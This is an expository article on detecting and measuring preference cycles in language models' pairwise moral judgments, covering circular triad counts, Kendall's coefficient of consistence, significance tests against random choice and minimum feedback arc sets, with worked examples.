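# Counting preference cycles in language model pairwise moral comparisons

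## What a preference cycle is and what a pairwise moral experiment records

A preference cycle is a set of choices between pairs of things that runs in a circle. For example, a researcher presents three wrongs, two at a time, to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and asks which is morally worse. In the first, a staff member talks loudly over a mayor's public speech (the interruption). In the second, a boy tells a woman that she looks just like her overweight bulldog (the insult). In the third, a former US general says in public that he would never buy an American product (the boycott). The model picks the interruption as worse than the insult, the insult as worse than the boycott, and the boycott as worse than the interruption.

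*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a cycle over exactly these three wrongs in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, whichever wrong the question listed first. The results don't give the direction of the cycle, which could equally run the other way.

No ranking can reproduce such answers. Whichever of the three wrongs a ranking puts at the top, the model has picked another as worse. Numerical scores fail for the same reason. If a higher score means a worse wrong, the interruption must score above the insult, the insult above the boycott, and the boycott above the interruption, so the interruption would have to score above itself. Three pairs with two possible answers each allow eight patterns, but three wrongs have only six possible rankings, and each ranking accounts for one pattern. The remaining two patterns are the circle and its reverse.

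Cycles matter to anyone who wants a ranking from a model, because pairwise questions are a common way to get one. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that compare households in need of housing and patients in an emergency department. Where those comparisons form a cycle, a person's place in the queue depends on how the ranking method happens to break it. Wasson and colleagues have a more basic worry. In their example, a model whose choices between military targets form a cycle could not have been choosing whichever target was least wrong to attack.

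### Transitivity and completeness

A preference cycle violates transitivity. A judge's verdicts are transitive if, whenever the judge finds item x worse than item y and item y worse than item z, the judge also finds x worse than z. An item is anything being compared, such as a described wrong or a person at risk.

A ranking requires completeness as well as transitivity. Completeness means that for any two items, either one is worse or the two are equally bad. Suppose the model picks the interruption over the insult but declines to compare the boycott with either. These responses don't violate transitivity, because there is no chain of two verdicts to test. But the boycott could go at the top, in the middle or at the bottom of the ranking, and each position would imply verdicts the model didn't give. Giving every item a score ensures completeness, because any two numbers are either equal or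 in some order.

When a finite set of items meets both conditions, scores that match the verdicts always exist. Only the order of the scores matters, so 3, 2 and 1 fit a given ranking exactly as well as 100, 2 and 1.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests language models for completeness, transitivity and two other axioms of rational choice. Most moral experiments instead ensure completeness by design, by asking a question that doesn't let the model decline to choose. Transitivity can still fail. A model with no settled answer on a pair still has to give one, and that answer looks the same in the data as a settled one.

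### The experiment, step by step

The researcher first chooses the items. Wasson and colleagues used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or respect for authority. They arranged these in six sets of seven by how severe human raters had found them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses 50 possible victims from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should hit when it must hit someone. Each victim is a type of pedestrian, such as a male executive or an old woman, sometimes with a note on whether the person is crossing legally.

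A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each item pairs with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Three items make 3 pairs, seven make 21, and fifty make 1,225. The number of ways to answer inconsistently grows much faster than the number of pairs. Wasson and colleagues point out that 21 pairs allow 2,097,152 patterns of answers, of which only 5,040, or 0.24%, match some ranking of the seven items, so a model that answered at random would almost never produce a consistent ranking.

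Then the researcher makes the model choose one item from each pair. Wasson and colleagues labelled the two wrongs "Situation 1" and "Situation 2", asked which was morally worse, and told the model to reply with only a number. Chawla and colleagues asked which of two people should be sacrificed and labelled them with randomly drawn letters, so that a preference for a particular letter could not favour any one victim. The model normally answers each question with no memory of its earlier answers, so it cannot notice and correct an inconsistency.

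The model replies in text, which researchers must convert into data. Chawla and colleagues kept a reply only if it named one of the two labels offered. For models that write out their reasoning first, they took the answer that came after it. Pokharel and colleagues asked for a decision and a short justification, and found that occasionally the decision was for one case while the justification supported the other. They used a second language model to extract the final decision from the whole reply. In such cases the verdict, meaning the model's single answer to one question about one pair, depends partly on the parser.

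Finally, the researcher stores the result, usually in a square table with a row and a column for every item. The "winner" of a pair is whichever item the model picks in answer to the question, which can be misleading. In Chawla and colleagues' Moral Machine data, the winner is the person the model would sacrifice, so a person with a high score gets little protection from the model.

The order of the options can distort a model's verdict. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o, given a non-moral choice between $3,000 and a car, answered "A" whichever option had that label. Researchers also need a rule for refusals and ties before they start counting, because with n options, a pair without a winner leaves all n − 2 triples that contain it incomplete.

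### How a model draws an answer, and what temperature does

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, a single character or a number. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. If the answer to a moral question is the token "1" or "2", the model might give "1" a probability of 0.70 and "2" a probability of 0.30. Asked the same question many times, it would answer "1" about seven times in ten.

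Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At any temperature T above 0, the odds between two tokens become the original odds raised to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of 7 to 3, giving 49 to 9, and raises the probability of "1" from 0.70 to 0.84. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the original odds and lowers the probability to 0.60. At 0.1, the setting Pokharel and colleagues used, it would be above 0.999. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so a preference of 0.51 and one of 0.99 produce identical answers. The cycle rate a study reports therefore depends partly on this setting.

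### Three records of the same three pairs

Experimenters record the model's answers in three forms. The figures below are invented, but they could all come from one model answering the same three questions.

| Pair | One verdict | Counts over 20 repeats | Probability from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption or insult | Interruption | 15 to 5 | 0.70 to 0.30 |
| Insult or boycott | Insult | 12 to 8 | 0.65 to 0.35 |
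| Boycott or interruption | Boycott | 13 to 7 | 0.60 to 0.40 |

The simplest record is one verdict per pair. In each of their small trials, Pokharel and colleagues had a model compare all 435 pairs of 30 cases, with the two cases in each pair shown in random order, and recorded a 1 or a 0 for each pair. This kind of record is easy to check for cycles, but it doesn't show how close any of the verdicts were.

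Asking the same question K times and counting how often each item wins restores some of that. Mazeika and colleagues asked most of their questions ten times at temperature 1. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025), which used gambles rather than moral wrongs, ran ten random seeds in each option order and pooled the results, giving only 20 answers per pair. A fair coin gives 13 or more heads in 20 tosses about 13% of the time, so the last row of the table would be weak evidence that the model favours the boycott at all. Pooling over option order also hides the difference between a model that wavers and one that always picks the first option, since either could produce a total of 10 to 10.

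The third record uses the model's token probabilities instead of a sampled answer. If the reply has to begin with "1" or "2", the researcher can read the probabilities of those two tokens and rescale them to sum to one. With 0.686 on "1", 0.294 on "2" and 0.02 on everything else, the result is 0.70 to 0.30. Wasson and colleagues used this method, with the temperature set to 1 so that it would not alter the probabilities. Rescaling changed very little, since the two labels together held at least 98% of the probability on average in every model. Google's Gemini sometimes assigned probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%.

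This method reads off a choice probability, the probability that the model picks one item of a pair over the other under fixed conditions. Counts over repeated trials estimate the same probability. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that treating the first token as the model's choice is an assumption. The method captures the answer before any written reasoning, and a model that reasons first may choose differently.

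### Cycles in the verdicts and cycles in the probabilities

Transitivity is a condition on fixed preferences and involves no probabilities, but a language model's answers vary from one draw to the next. Song and colleagues treat this as the main conceptual difficulty in testing transitivity, one that psychologists met long ago with human subjects. Researchers can check whether a set of recorded verdicts contains a cycle by inspecting it, but whether the model's choice probabilities contain a cycle is a separate question. By the simplest standard, they do if each item beats the next with a probability above one half, and the last beats the first with a probability above one half.

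Verdicts can easily form a cycle when the underlying probabilities do not, and vice versa. The probabilities in the table form a cycle by that standard, but a researcher who draws one verdict per pair will see a cycle in only 31.5% of attempts (0.70 × 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.273 for that cycle, plus 0.30 × 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.042 for its reverse). If the model instead picked the interruption over the boycott with probability 0.60, and the other entries stayed the same, the probabilities would fit a ranking, with the interruption worst, then the insult, then the boycott. One verdict per pair would still produce a cycle in 24.5% of attempts. With one round of verdicts on a single triple, a researcher can hardly distinguish a model whose probabilities form a cycle from one whose probabilities do not.

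Repeated answers can provide better evidence, but looking at the counts is not enough. Chawla and colleagues report a cycle from GPT-OSS 20B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. It chose to sacrifice the male athlete rather than the male executive, the male executive rather than the old woman and, by a strong margin, the old woman rather than the male athlete. These counts form a cycle, but chance could have produced it. The researchers therefore simulated how much inconsistency random draws around a single ranking would produce across all 50 victims, and the model's answers were more inconsistent than that.

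Probabilities read from the first token have no sampling error of this kind, because the same prompt under the same settings returns the same values every time. A cycle found in these probabilities is therefore not due to sampling chance, but it has been shown only for the exact wording and option order tested. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the two situations in every question, 8 of their 30 combinations of model and severity level changed from having a cycle to having none, or the reverse.

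## Counting circular triads and computing Kendall's coefficient of consistence

A check for cycles gives the same result whether a model's verdicts contain one cycle among seven wrongs or thousands among fifty, so it doesn't show how inconsistent the model is. The standard way to measure inconsistency is to count the groups of three items whose verdicts form a cycle. The statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith introduced this method in *On the method of paired comparisons* (1940). One of their examples was a dog choosing between six foods, two at a time.

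The method needs a tournament, which is a complete set of verdicts with exactly one winner for every pair of items. A single verdict per pair already gives one. With repeated answers or token probabilities, the researcher can count the item chosen more often, or given the higher probability, as the winner of each pair, but this discards the margin.

### Going through every triad

A triad is any three of the items. There are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triads among n items, written C(n,3), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Seven items contain 35 triads, and fifty contain 19,600.

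For each triad, a program looks up the three verdicts and counts each item's wins. If one item wins twice, another once and the last not at all, the verdicts fit a ranking. Otherwise each item wins once, and the triad is circular. The number of circular triads is T, and dividing T by the total number of triads, C(n,3), gives the triad cycle rate, r. Pokharel and colleagues call r the inconsistency rate. Their printed formula divides by the number of pairs, which is a misprint, because their verbal definition and later equations use the number of triads.

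Of the 20 triads in the dog's choices, 5 are circular. The University of Tübingen's *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency*, the manual page for an R function that counts circular triads, lists all five. The dog chose meat over every other food except apple, and chose every other food except meat over apple. Four of the circular triads therefore consist of meat, apple and one other food. The fifth is biscuit over pear, pear over cheese and cheese over biscuit. Such a list is useful alongside the total because readers can see when most of the inconsistency comes from a single odd choice, here apple over meat.

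### The win-count formula

There is a shortcut that avoids going through the triads. If s is the number of wins an item has, then

T = C(n,3) − Σ C(s,2),

where the sum runs over all the items and C(s,2) equals s(s − 1)/2.

The formula works because every non-circular triad has exactly one item that beats the other two. An item with s wins beats both other items in C(s,2) triads, one for each pair of items it has beaten. Summing C(s,2) over all items therefore counts each non-circular triad once, and subtracting that sum from the total of C(n,3) triads gives the number of circular triads.

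Suppose a model compares seven wrongs, A to G, and its verdicts all follow an order from A, the worst, to G, the least bad, except that its verdict on A and G is reversed.

| Wrong | Judged worse than | Wins (s) | C(s,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E, F | 5 | 10 |
| B | C, D, E, F, G | 5 | 10 |
| C | D, E, F, G | 4 | 6 |
| D | E, F, G | 3 | 3 |
| E | F, G | 2 | 1 |
| F | G | 1 | 0 |
| G | A | 1 | 0 |

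The last column adds up to 30, so T = 35 − 30 = 5. Checking the triads one by one gives the same count. Any triad missing A or G still follows the perfect order. The five triads that contain both are all circular, because A beats the third wrong, the third wrong beats G, and G beats A.

Reversing one verdict in a perfect order creates as many circular triads as there are items ranked between the two being compared. If the model had instead picked B as worse than A, the result would be another perfect order with the top two wrongs swapped, and T would be 0. T therefore does not count mistaken verdicts. The minimum feedback arc set, the smallest set of verdicts whose reversal leaves no cycle, measures inconsistency by how many verdicts must be reversed. In the example, reversing one verdict removes all five circular triads.

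### Why three items are enough

Any tournament with a longer cycle, such as A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, also contains at least one circular triad, so its triad count will be above zero.

To see why, consider the verdict between A and C in the four-item cycle, which must exist because a tournament includes every pair. If the model picked C over A, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If it picked A over C, then A, C and D form one. In a cycle of ten items, the same step either finds a circular triad immediately or leaves a cycle of nine by dropping one item, so repeating it eventually finds a circular triad.

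So T is 0 exactly when the verdicts fit a ranking. A theorem in Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix* gives an even quicker way to check this. The verdicts fit a ranking if and only if the win counts are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1, each occurring once. In the example, two wrongs have 5 wins and two have 1, so there must be a cycle.

However, tournaments with the same T can have different numbers of longer cycles. Beineke and Harary (1965), in *The Maximum Number of Strongly Connected Subtournaments*, give two five-item tournaments in which the items have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Both have three circular triads because their win counts are the same, but one has two cycles of length four and the other has three.

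### The maximum and the coefficient

A raw count is hard to compare across studies, since fifty items can form far more circular triads than seven. Kendall and Babington Smith therefore compared T with the maximum possible for the same number of items.

T is largest when the sum in the win-count formula is smallest, which happens when wins are spread as evenly as possible. Moving one win from an item with s wins to an item with t wins changes the sum by t − (s − 1), which is negative whenever s is at least t + 2. Seven items share 21 wins, so the most even split is 3 each. That gives 7 × 3 = 21 non-circular triads and leaves 14 circular ones. This split is possible because the seven items can be placed in a circle so that each beats the next three clockwise.

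For any odd n, the same calculation gives a maximum of n(n² − 1)/24. If n is even, the items cannot all have the same number of wins. The maximum is then n(n² − 4)/24, reached when half the items have n/2 wins and the other half have one fewer. Beineke and Harary show that removing one item from the clock-face arrangement for n + 1 items reaches this maximum. These formulas assume that every pair has a winner. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, points out that if the judge may call two items equal, new kinds of inconsistent triad become possible and the maximum rises, from 2 to 4 for four items.

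Kendall's coefficient of consistence, written ζ (the Greek letter zeta), is

ζ = 1 − T/Tmax,

where Tmax is the maximum. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for the most cyclic tournament possible. Some papers write "consistency" instead of "consistence". In the seven-item example, ζ = 1 − 5/14 = 0.64.

The triad cycle rate r in that example is only 5/35, or 14%, which may sound much better than a ζ of 0.64, although both describe the same verdicts. They differ because seven items can form at most 14 circular triads out of 35, so r cannot exceed 40%. The two measures are related by ζ = 1 − r × C(n,3)/Tmax. The multiplier C(n,3)/Tmax is 2.5 for seven items and about 3.8 for fifty, so the same r gives a lower ζ when there are more items.

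Pokharel and colleagues chose ζ because a practitioner can calculate it from the verdicts already collected, without knowing the correct ranking. This also limits what ζ can detect, and they note that a judge with a perfectly consistent bias would pass. An extreme case is a model that always chooses the first option. If the researcher lists the items and always presents the earlier one first, the model's verdicts reproduce the list order and ζ is 1, even though the model has no preference between any of the items. If the researcher instead randomizes the order separately for each pair, the model is equally likely to choose either item.

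### Comparing the count with coin flips

If each verdict were a coin flip, a triad would be circular with probability one quarter, because two of the eight possible patterns of verdicts on three items are circular. The expected number of circular triads among n items is therefore C(n,3)/4. Triads overlap, since every verdict belongs to n − 2 of them, but this doesn't affect the expected number.

Random choices among seven items produce an average of 8.75 circular triads, which corresponds to a ζ of 0.375. A low positive ζ is therefore not necessarily evidence of consistency. The dog had 5 circular triads out of a possible 8, which also gives a ζ of 0.375. Coin flips over six items produce the same number on average (20/4 = 5), although a comment in the University of Tübingen manual calls the dog's result moderate consistency.

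To test a count against this baseline, a researcher works out how often coin flips would produce T circular triads or fewer. Exact tables exist for small n. Of the 2,097,152 possible sets of verdicts on seven items, 234,864 have five circular triads or fewer, so the p-value for the seven-item example is 0.112. That result is not significantly better than coin flips at the usual 5% level, even though the model followed a perfect order in 20 of 21 verdicts. The p-value for the dog example is 0.51.

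Iida lists the largest numbers of circular triads that pass a test against random choice at the 5% level: 3 for seven items, 7 for eight and 13 for nine. With five items or fewer, no count can pass, because deciding each pair among five items by coin flip gives a perfect ranking 11.7% of the time.

For larger n, Kendall's test uses an approximation based on the chi-square distribution, a standard distribution in statistics. The researcher calculates

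χ² = 8/(n − 4) × (C(n,3)/4 − T − ½) + ν, with ν = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/(n − 4)²,

and finds the probability that a chi-square variable with ν degrees of freedom is at least this large. The ½ corrects for the fact that T can only be a whole number. Fewer circular triads give a larger χ² and a smaller p-value. In the seven-item example, χ² is 32.0 and ν is 23.3, which gives a p-value of about 0.11, close to the exact one. The University of Tübingen manual warns that the approximation may be wrong below eight items, and it is unavailable for four or fewer.

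### Why beating coin flips is a weak standard

With many items, the test becomes very easy to pass. Coin flips over fifty items produce 4,900 circular triads on average, and by the chi-square approximation a model passes at the 5% level with about 4,790. At that count, 24.4% of triads are circular, compared with 25% expected by chance, and ζ is 0.08. This would be good evidence that the verdicts are not all coin flips, but the ranking would still be too inconsistent to be useful.

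Even a model with a much better score may be guessing on many pairs. Suppose a model always judges any of 25 grave wrongs to be worse than any of 25 petty ones, but flips a coin when both wrongs come from the same group. It guesses on 600 of the 1,225 pairs. A triad with members of both groups cannot be circular, because the wrong that is alone in its group is judged either worse than both others or less bad than both. On average, 1,150 of the remaining triads are circular, so ζ is about 0.78 and the p-value is practically zero.

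Models that judge in different ways can produce the same number of circular triads. One model might always pick the same one of seven wrongs as the worst but choose at random in the 15 comparisons among the other six. Those six form 20 triads, each with a 1/4 chance of being circular, so this model produces 5 circular triads on average. A model that ranks all seven wrongs consistently, except for one reversed verdict between the worst and the least bad, also produces 5.

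*The centennial of the pecking order*, a review of research on dominance among animals, reports that dominance hierarchies vary in structure but are consistently more transitive than expected by chance.

Rejecting the coin-flip hypothesis also doesn't show that a judge is transitive. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* ran two tests on a non-moral choice, which genotype of mate the flies preferred. In the first, the researchers reversed preferences at random 100,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data were at least as transitive as the real data. In the second, they assumed that preferences were transitive and looked for evidence against it. A small p-value is evidence for transitivity in the first test but against it in the second. A judge can easily produce far fewer cycles than coin flips would, but more than a transitive judge would produce by occasional error.

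The meaning of a high count also depends on what the researcher assumes. Iida contrasts two uses of Kendall's test. In sensory testing, where people compare tastes or smells, researchers assume that the samples have a true order and use the test to check whether the taster is competent. In the analytic hierarchy process, a method for making decisions by comparing criteria in pairs, Iida assumes that the judge is competent and uses the test to check whether the items can be ranked. Neither assumption is safe for moral wrongs. Kendall and Babington Smith offered two basic explanations for cycles and allowed that several causes could operate at once. The items may differ by less than the judge can detect, or the property being judged may not vary along a single line. A model might produce a cycle because three wrongs are almost equally bad, or because it judges one pair by harm and another by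 disrespect, and T would be the same in either case.

### When some pairs are missing

Asking about every pair takes many queries when the list is long, since 200 cases make 19,900 pairs. In *The Structure of Cyclic Paired-Comparison Designs*, David reports two minimum requirements that Kendall set for an experiment that uses only some of the pairs. Every item should appear equally often, and it should be impossible to split the items into two groups with no comparison between them.

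An experiment can meet both requirements and still be useless for counting triads. Suppose a researcher arranges six wrongs in a ring and asks the model to compare only neighbours. Each wrong appears twice and the ring connects them all, but no triad has verdicts on all three of its pairs. The model could judge each wrong worse than the next, forming a cycle of six, and the data would contain no circular triad. The argument for shortening a cycle fails here because it needs verdicts the researcher never collected. With incomplete data, finding no circular triads doesn't prove that there are no cycles.

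The win-count formula also fails, since an item may have few wins only because the researcher seldom asked about it. Biologists have a similar problem when some animals in a group never interact. *Dominance relationships in a family pack of captive arctic wolves* explains that the usual index of how closely a group fits a linear hierarchy is too low when pairs are missing. Shizuka and McDonald (2012), in *A social network perspective on measurements of dominance hierarchies*, propose using only sets of three animals that have all interacted with one another.

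Pokharel and colleagues use the same idea to estimate ζ. They take only the complete triads, meaning those with all three verdicts, and use the share that are circular, r̂, as the estimate of r. They then estimate ζ as 1 − r̂ × C(n,3)/Tmax, where n is the total number of items.

The estimate is unbiased if the researcher chooses pairs at random, with every pair equally likely to be included. Some samples will contain more complete triads than others, but whatever the number, every triad is equally likely to be among them, because the choice does not depend on which items are in a pair or on the verdicts. The complete triads are therefore a fair sample of all the triads, and the average estimate over many such samples equals the true r. Since ζ is 1 minus a fixed multiple of r, its estimate is also unbiased.

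Asking about only some of the pairs reduces precision. If each pair is included independently with probability p, a triad is complete with probability p³, so the number of usable triads falls much faster than the number of questions. With fifty items, asking about half the pairs leaves an average of 2,450 complete triads out of 19,600, and asking about a tenth leaves about 20. If 5% of all triads were circular, a sample of 20 would contain one circular triad on average and often none.

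Missing pairs can reasonably be treated as random when a researcher samples pairs to save money, but not when a model refuses to answer. If a model declines mainly when two wrongs are close in severity, and those pairs are the most likely to appear in cycles, the complete triads will make the model look more consistent than it is. A similar bias can arise when a program uses earlier verdicts to choose the next pair, as many sorting methods do, because the verdicts then affect which triads are complete.

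## The fewest verdicts that must be reversed: minimum feedback arc sets

The size of the minimum feedback arc set measures inconsistency by counting verdicts instead of triads. The term comes from graph theory, which represents a tournament as points joined by arrows, or arcs, from the winner of each pair to the loser. A feedback arc set is any set of arcs whose reversal leaves no cycle, and the minimum is the smallest such set. Some definitions delete the arcs instead of reversing them, which can change which sets qualify. For example, deleting all three verdicts in a circular triad removes the cycle, but reversing them makes it run the other way. The two definitions agree for minimum sets, as Geladaris, Lionakis and Tollis (2022) note in *Computing a Feedback Arc Set Using PageRank*.

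Finding a minimum feedback arc set is the same problem as finding a ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts, and the size of the set equals that number of verdicts. Reversing every verdict that contradicts a given ranking makes all the verdicts fit it, so the contradicted verdicts form a feedback arc set. Conversely, reversing the verdicts in a feedback arc set leaves a tournament with no cycles. That tournament fits a ranking, which can contradict only the original verdicts that the researcher reversed.

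Patrick Slater proposed the measure for paired comparisons in 1961. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) calls the minimum number of reversals Slater's i, and any ranking that achieves it a nearest adjoining order. The problem has many other names. *An updated survey on the linear ordering problem for weighted or unweighted tournaments* (2010) lists Slater's problem, Kemeny's problem, median order and reversing set among its keywords. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation and Betweenness* (2010) describes it as finding the ranking of players with the fewest upsets, meaning wins by the lower-ranked player.

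### Why the number of reversals and ζ can disagree

The two measures can disagree because a reversed verdict lowers ζ more when the two items are further apart in the order. To see how much more, number the items from 1 to n in a perfect order, and suppose the model reverses its verdict on items i and j, where i ranks higher. Only triads that contain both items can change, so the result depends on the third item, k:

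- If k ranks above both, it beats both, and the triad is not circular.
- If k ranks below both, it loses to both, and the triad is not circular.
- If k ranks between them, i beats k, k beats j and j now beats i, so the triad is circular.

There are j − i − 1 items between i and j, so the reversal creates j − i − 1 circular triads.

In the earlier example of seven wrongs, A to G, the model reversed only its verdict on the first and the last, which created 7 − 1 − 1 = 5 circular triads. Now suppose it gets that pair right but reverses two others, A versus C and D versus F. Each reversal creates one circular triad.

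| | A and G reversed | A and C, D and F reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Circular triads (T) | 5 | 2 |
| Coefficient of consistence (ζ) | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Minimum number of reversals | 1 | 2 |

The second set of verdicts is more consistent by ζ but less consistent by the number of reversals. It needs two reversals because its two circular triads, ABC and DEF, share no pair, so no single reversal can break both.

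However, the number of circular triads, T, sets a lower bound on the minimum number of reversals. Every circular triad must contain at least one reversed verdict, and each verdict belongs to n − 2 triads, so at least T/(n − 2) verdicts must be reversed. A reader can compute this bound from a published triad count without having the verdicts. If 5% of the triads among fifty items are circular, T is 980, and any ranking must contradict at least 21 of the 1,225 verdicts.

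Which measure is more informative depends on how the errors arise. If a parser occasionally misreads a reply, it is as likely to do so for A and G as for any other pair. The number of reversals suits that case, because one misread verdict can add at most 1 to it but as much as 5 to T. If a model instead errs mainly on wrongs of similar severity, judging the least bad of seven to be worse than the worst is much harder to explain as a slip than two reversals between wrongs two places apart. T suits that case because it gives more weight to reversals between wrongs further apart in the ranking.

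### When each pair has several answers

When each pair is judged several times, the simplest approach is to take the majority verdict on each pair and then look for the fewest reversals that produce a ranking. Maas and colleagues did this with a cancer patient who compared 12 treatment outcomes and judged each pair three times. The majority verdicts contained a cycle running through all 12 outcomes, but reversing only 4 of the 66 verdicts produced a ranking.

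When each pair is compared 20 times, however, this approach counts reversing a 20 to 0 verdict the same as reversing an 11 to 9 verdict. The weighted version gives each reversal a weight equal to the winning margin, so the first has weight 20 and the second has weight 2. The best ranking is then the one that requires reversals with the lowest total weight.

The two versions can pick different rankings. In an example from Maas and colleagues, a judge compares each pair of four items, w, x, y and z, three times. The judge always picks x over y, x over z, y over z and z over w, but picks w over x and w over y only two times out of three. The majority verdicts form a cycle from w to x to y to z and back to w. The version that minimizes the number of reversals reverses only the unanimous verdict for z over w, which has a margin of 3, and gives the order w, x, y, z. The version that minimizes the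 total margin of the reversed verdicts gives the order x, y, z, w, which reverses two verdicts with margins of 1 each, for a total of 2. Maas and colleagues prefer the second order. They describe a judge who follows a fixed rule on most pairs and chooses at random when the rule doesn't settle the matter. Such a judge could give exactly these answers, in which case the unanimous verdict would be genuine and the two narrow ones would be guesses.

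Their own method goes further and never reverses a unanimous verdict. It accepts the most one-sided verdicts first, and these override narrower ones, which can go badly wrong. In a case they credit to a referee, 99 items each beat item w by 6 to 5, but w beats the top item by 7 to 4. Their method puts w first, which contradicts 99 verdicts to keep one. Minimizing the total margin of the reversed verdicts would put w last, with a total of 3 instead of 99.

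Some researchers count all the verdicts a ranking contradicts, instead of only the margins of the majorities it reverses. In *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017), the penalty for ranking one item above another is the weight of the evidence the other way. For a pair that splits 15 to 5, a ranking adds 5 to its total if it agrees with the majority and 15 if it doesn't, while the margin version adds 0 or 10. The difference is 10 either way, so both versions have the same best rankings. However, the totals differ, as *Approximation Schemes for the Betweenness Problem in Tournaments and Related Ranking Problems* (2009) points out, and a ranking that comes within 10% of the best total under one version may not do so under the other. If each repeat is one vote, the version that counts all contradicted verdicts is Kemeny's rule from voting theory, which picks the ranking with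 the fewest disagreements across all voters.

Other weights do change the best ranking. Singh (1976) proposed the squared margin divided by the number of repeats in *A Note on Paired Comparison Rankings*. This gives a 20 to 0 verdict a hundred times the weight of an 11 to 9 verdict, while the unsquared margin gives it ten times the weight. Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) use the logarithm of the odds in *Close and Sort*, which gives the ranking with the highest likelihood if the pairs are independent. In their four-item example, the fewest-reversals order contradicts one verdict with a weight of 25, while the best weighted order contradicts two with weights of 5 and 6. In their simulations of one family of preference patterns that allows cycles, the fewest-reversals order differed from the best weighted order in 14.7% of cases with four items and 63.6% with 32.

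### Finding the exact minimum

A researcher can calculate T from the win counts alone, but nobody knows a comparably quick method for finding the minimum feedback arc set. The problem is NP-hard, even for tournaments. A method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of n would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found such a method. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) shows that deciding whether a particular item comes first in some best ranking is at least as hard. Pokharel and colleagues say they use ζ partly because it requires no optimization step.

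For short lists this hardly matters. Seven wrongs have 5,040 possible orders, and a computer can check them all almost instantly.

Dynamic programming can handle longer lists because it works with subsets of the items instead of complete orders. For each subset, the program finds the smallest number of verdicts that any order of those items contradicts. A single item has no verdicts to contradict, so its number is 0. For a larger subset, the program tries each item in last place, looks up the stored result for the others and adds one for each of the others that this item beat. The lowest total is the result for that subset. The result for the whole list is the fewest verdicts that must be reversed. The running time grows roughly as n × 2ⁿ for n items. Liu and colleagues report that 18 items took 0.44 seconds. At that rate, the 30 cases in each of Pokharel and colleagues' small trials would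 take about 50 minutes, and the 50 Moral Machine victims would take more than 160 years.

Integer programming is the better choice for fifty items. The researcher creates one yes-or-no variable for each pair, recording which item ranks higher, and two constraints for each triad, ruling out its two circular patterns. These constraints also rule out longer cycles, because any tournament with a cycle contains a circular triad. Fifty items need 1,225 variables and 39,200 constraints. A standard solver then looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts, or the verdicts with the lowest total weight. If it runs out of time, it can still give a lower bound on the true minimum. *A branch-and-bound algorithm to solve the linear ordering problem for weighted tournaments* (2006) describes free software for the same purpose.

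Real data are often easier than the worst case. If every item in one group beats every item in another, no cycle can include members of both, so the researcher can solve each group separately. In the example where the verdicts between A and C and between D and F are reversed, the items split into three such groups, in order: {A, B, C}, {D, E, F} and {G}. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation and Betweenness* studies methods whose running time depends mainly on the number of reversals needed, so they run fastest when the verdicts are nearly consistent.

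### The Eades heuristic

For larger problems, researchers often use a heuristic, a quick method that finds a good order but not necessarily the best one. A common choice dates from 1993, when Eades, Lin and Smyth published *A fast and effective heuristic for the feedback arc set problem*. It builds a ranking from both ends, using a top list and a bottom list, and repeats three steps until no items remain:

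1. While some item loses to all the other remaining items, move it to the front of the bottom list.
2. While some item beats all the other remaining items, move it to the end of the top list.
3. Otherwise, take the item with the largest number of wins minus losses against the remaining items and move it to the end of the top list.

The program then joins the two lists and counts the verdicts that contradict the resulting order.

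The number of contradictions a heuristic finds is never below the minimum, because the heuristic produces one order of the items and the minimum is the lowest number over all orders. A study that relies on a heuristic can therefore overstate a model's inconsistency but not understate it.

The overstatement can be large even with seven items. In the example with A and G reversed, no item wins or loses all its comparisons, so the program starts with step 3. A and B tie, each with five wins and one loss. If the program takes A first, it finds the order A to G, which contradicts one verdict. If it takes B first, A and C tie next, and further ties follow. Breaking every tie against A produces the order B, C, D, E, F, G, A, which contradicts five verdicts. Running the heuristic many times with random tie-breaking and keeping the lowest count helps guard against this and takes little compute.

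Eades and colleagues guarantee that the order their heuristic produces never contradicts more than half the verdicts minus a sixth of the number of items, which for seven items means at most 9 of 21. The number of contradicted verdicts can still be well above the minimum. On a network of word associations with 10,617 words, the heuristic gave a feedback arc set containing 18.89% of the arcs, while Geladaris and colleagues found one with 14.85% using a slower method. The true minimum for that network is unknown, but the heuristic's set was at least 27% larger than it. Most pairs of words in the network have no arc between them, so it is not a tournament, and the error for a full set of moral verdicts could be quite different.

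### Verdicts to inspect, and baselines

The main advantage of a minimum feedback arc set over a triad count is that it gives the researcher specific verdicts to check. When the model reverses A and G, all five circular triads share only that verdict, so the minimum set is unique. The researcher can ask about A and G again, swap the order of the options, and read the full reply in case the parser misread it.

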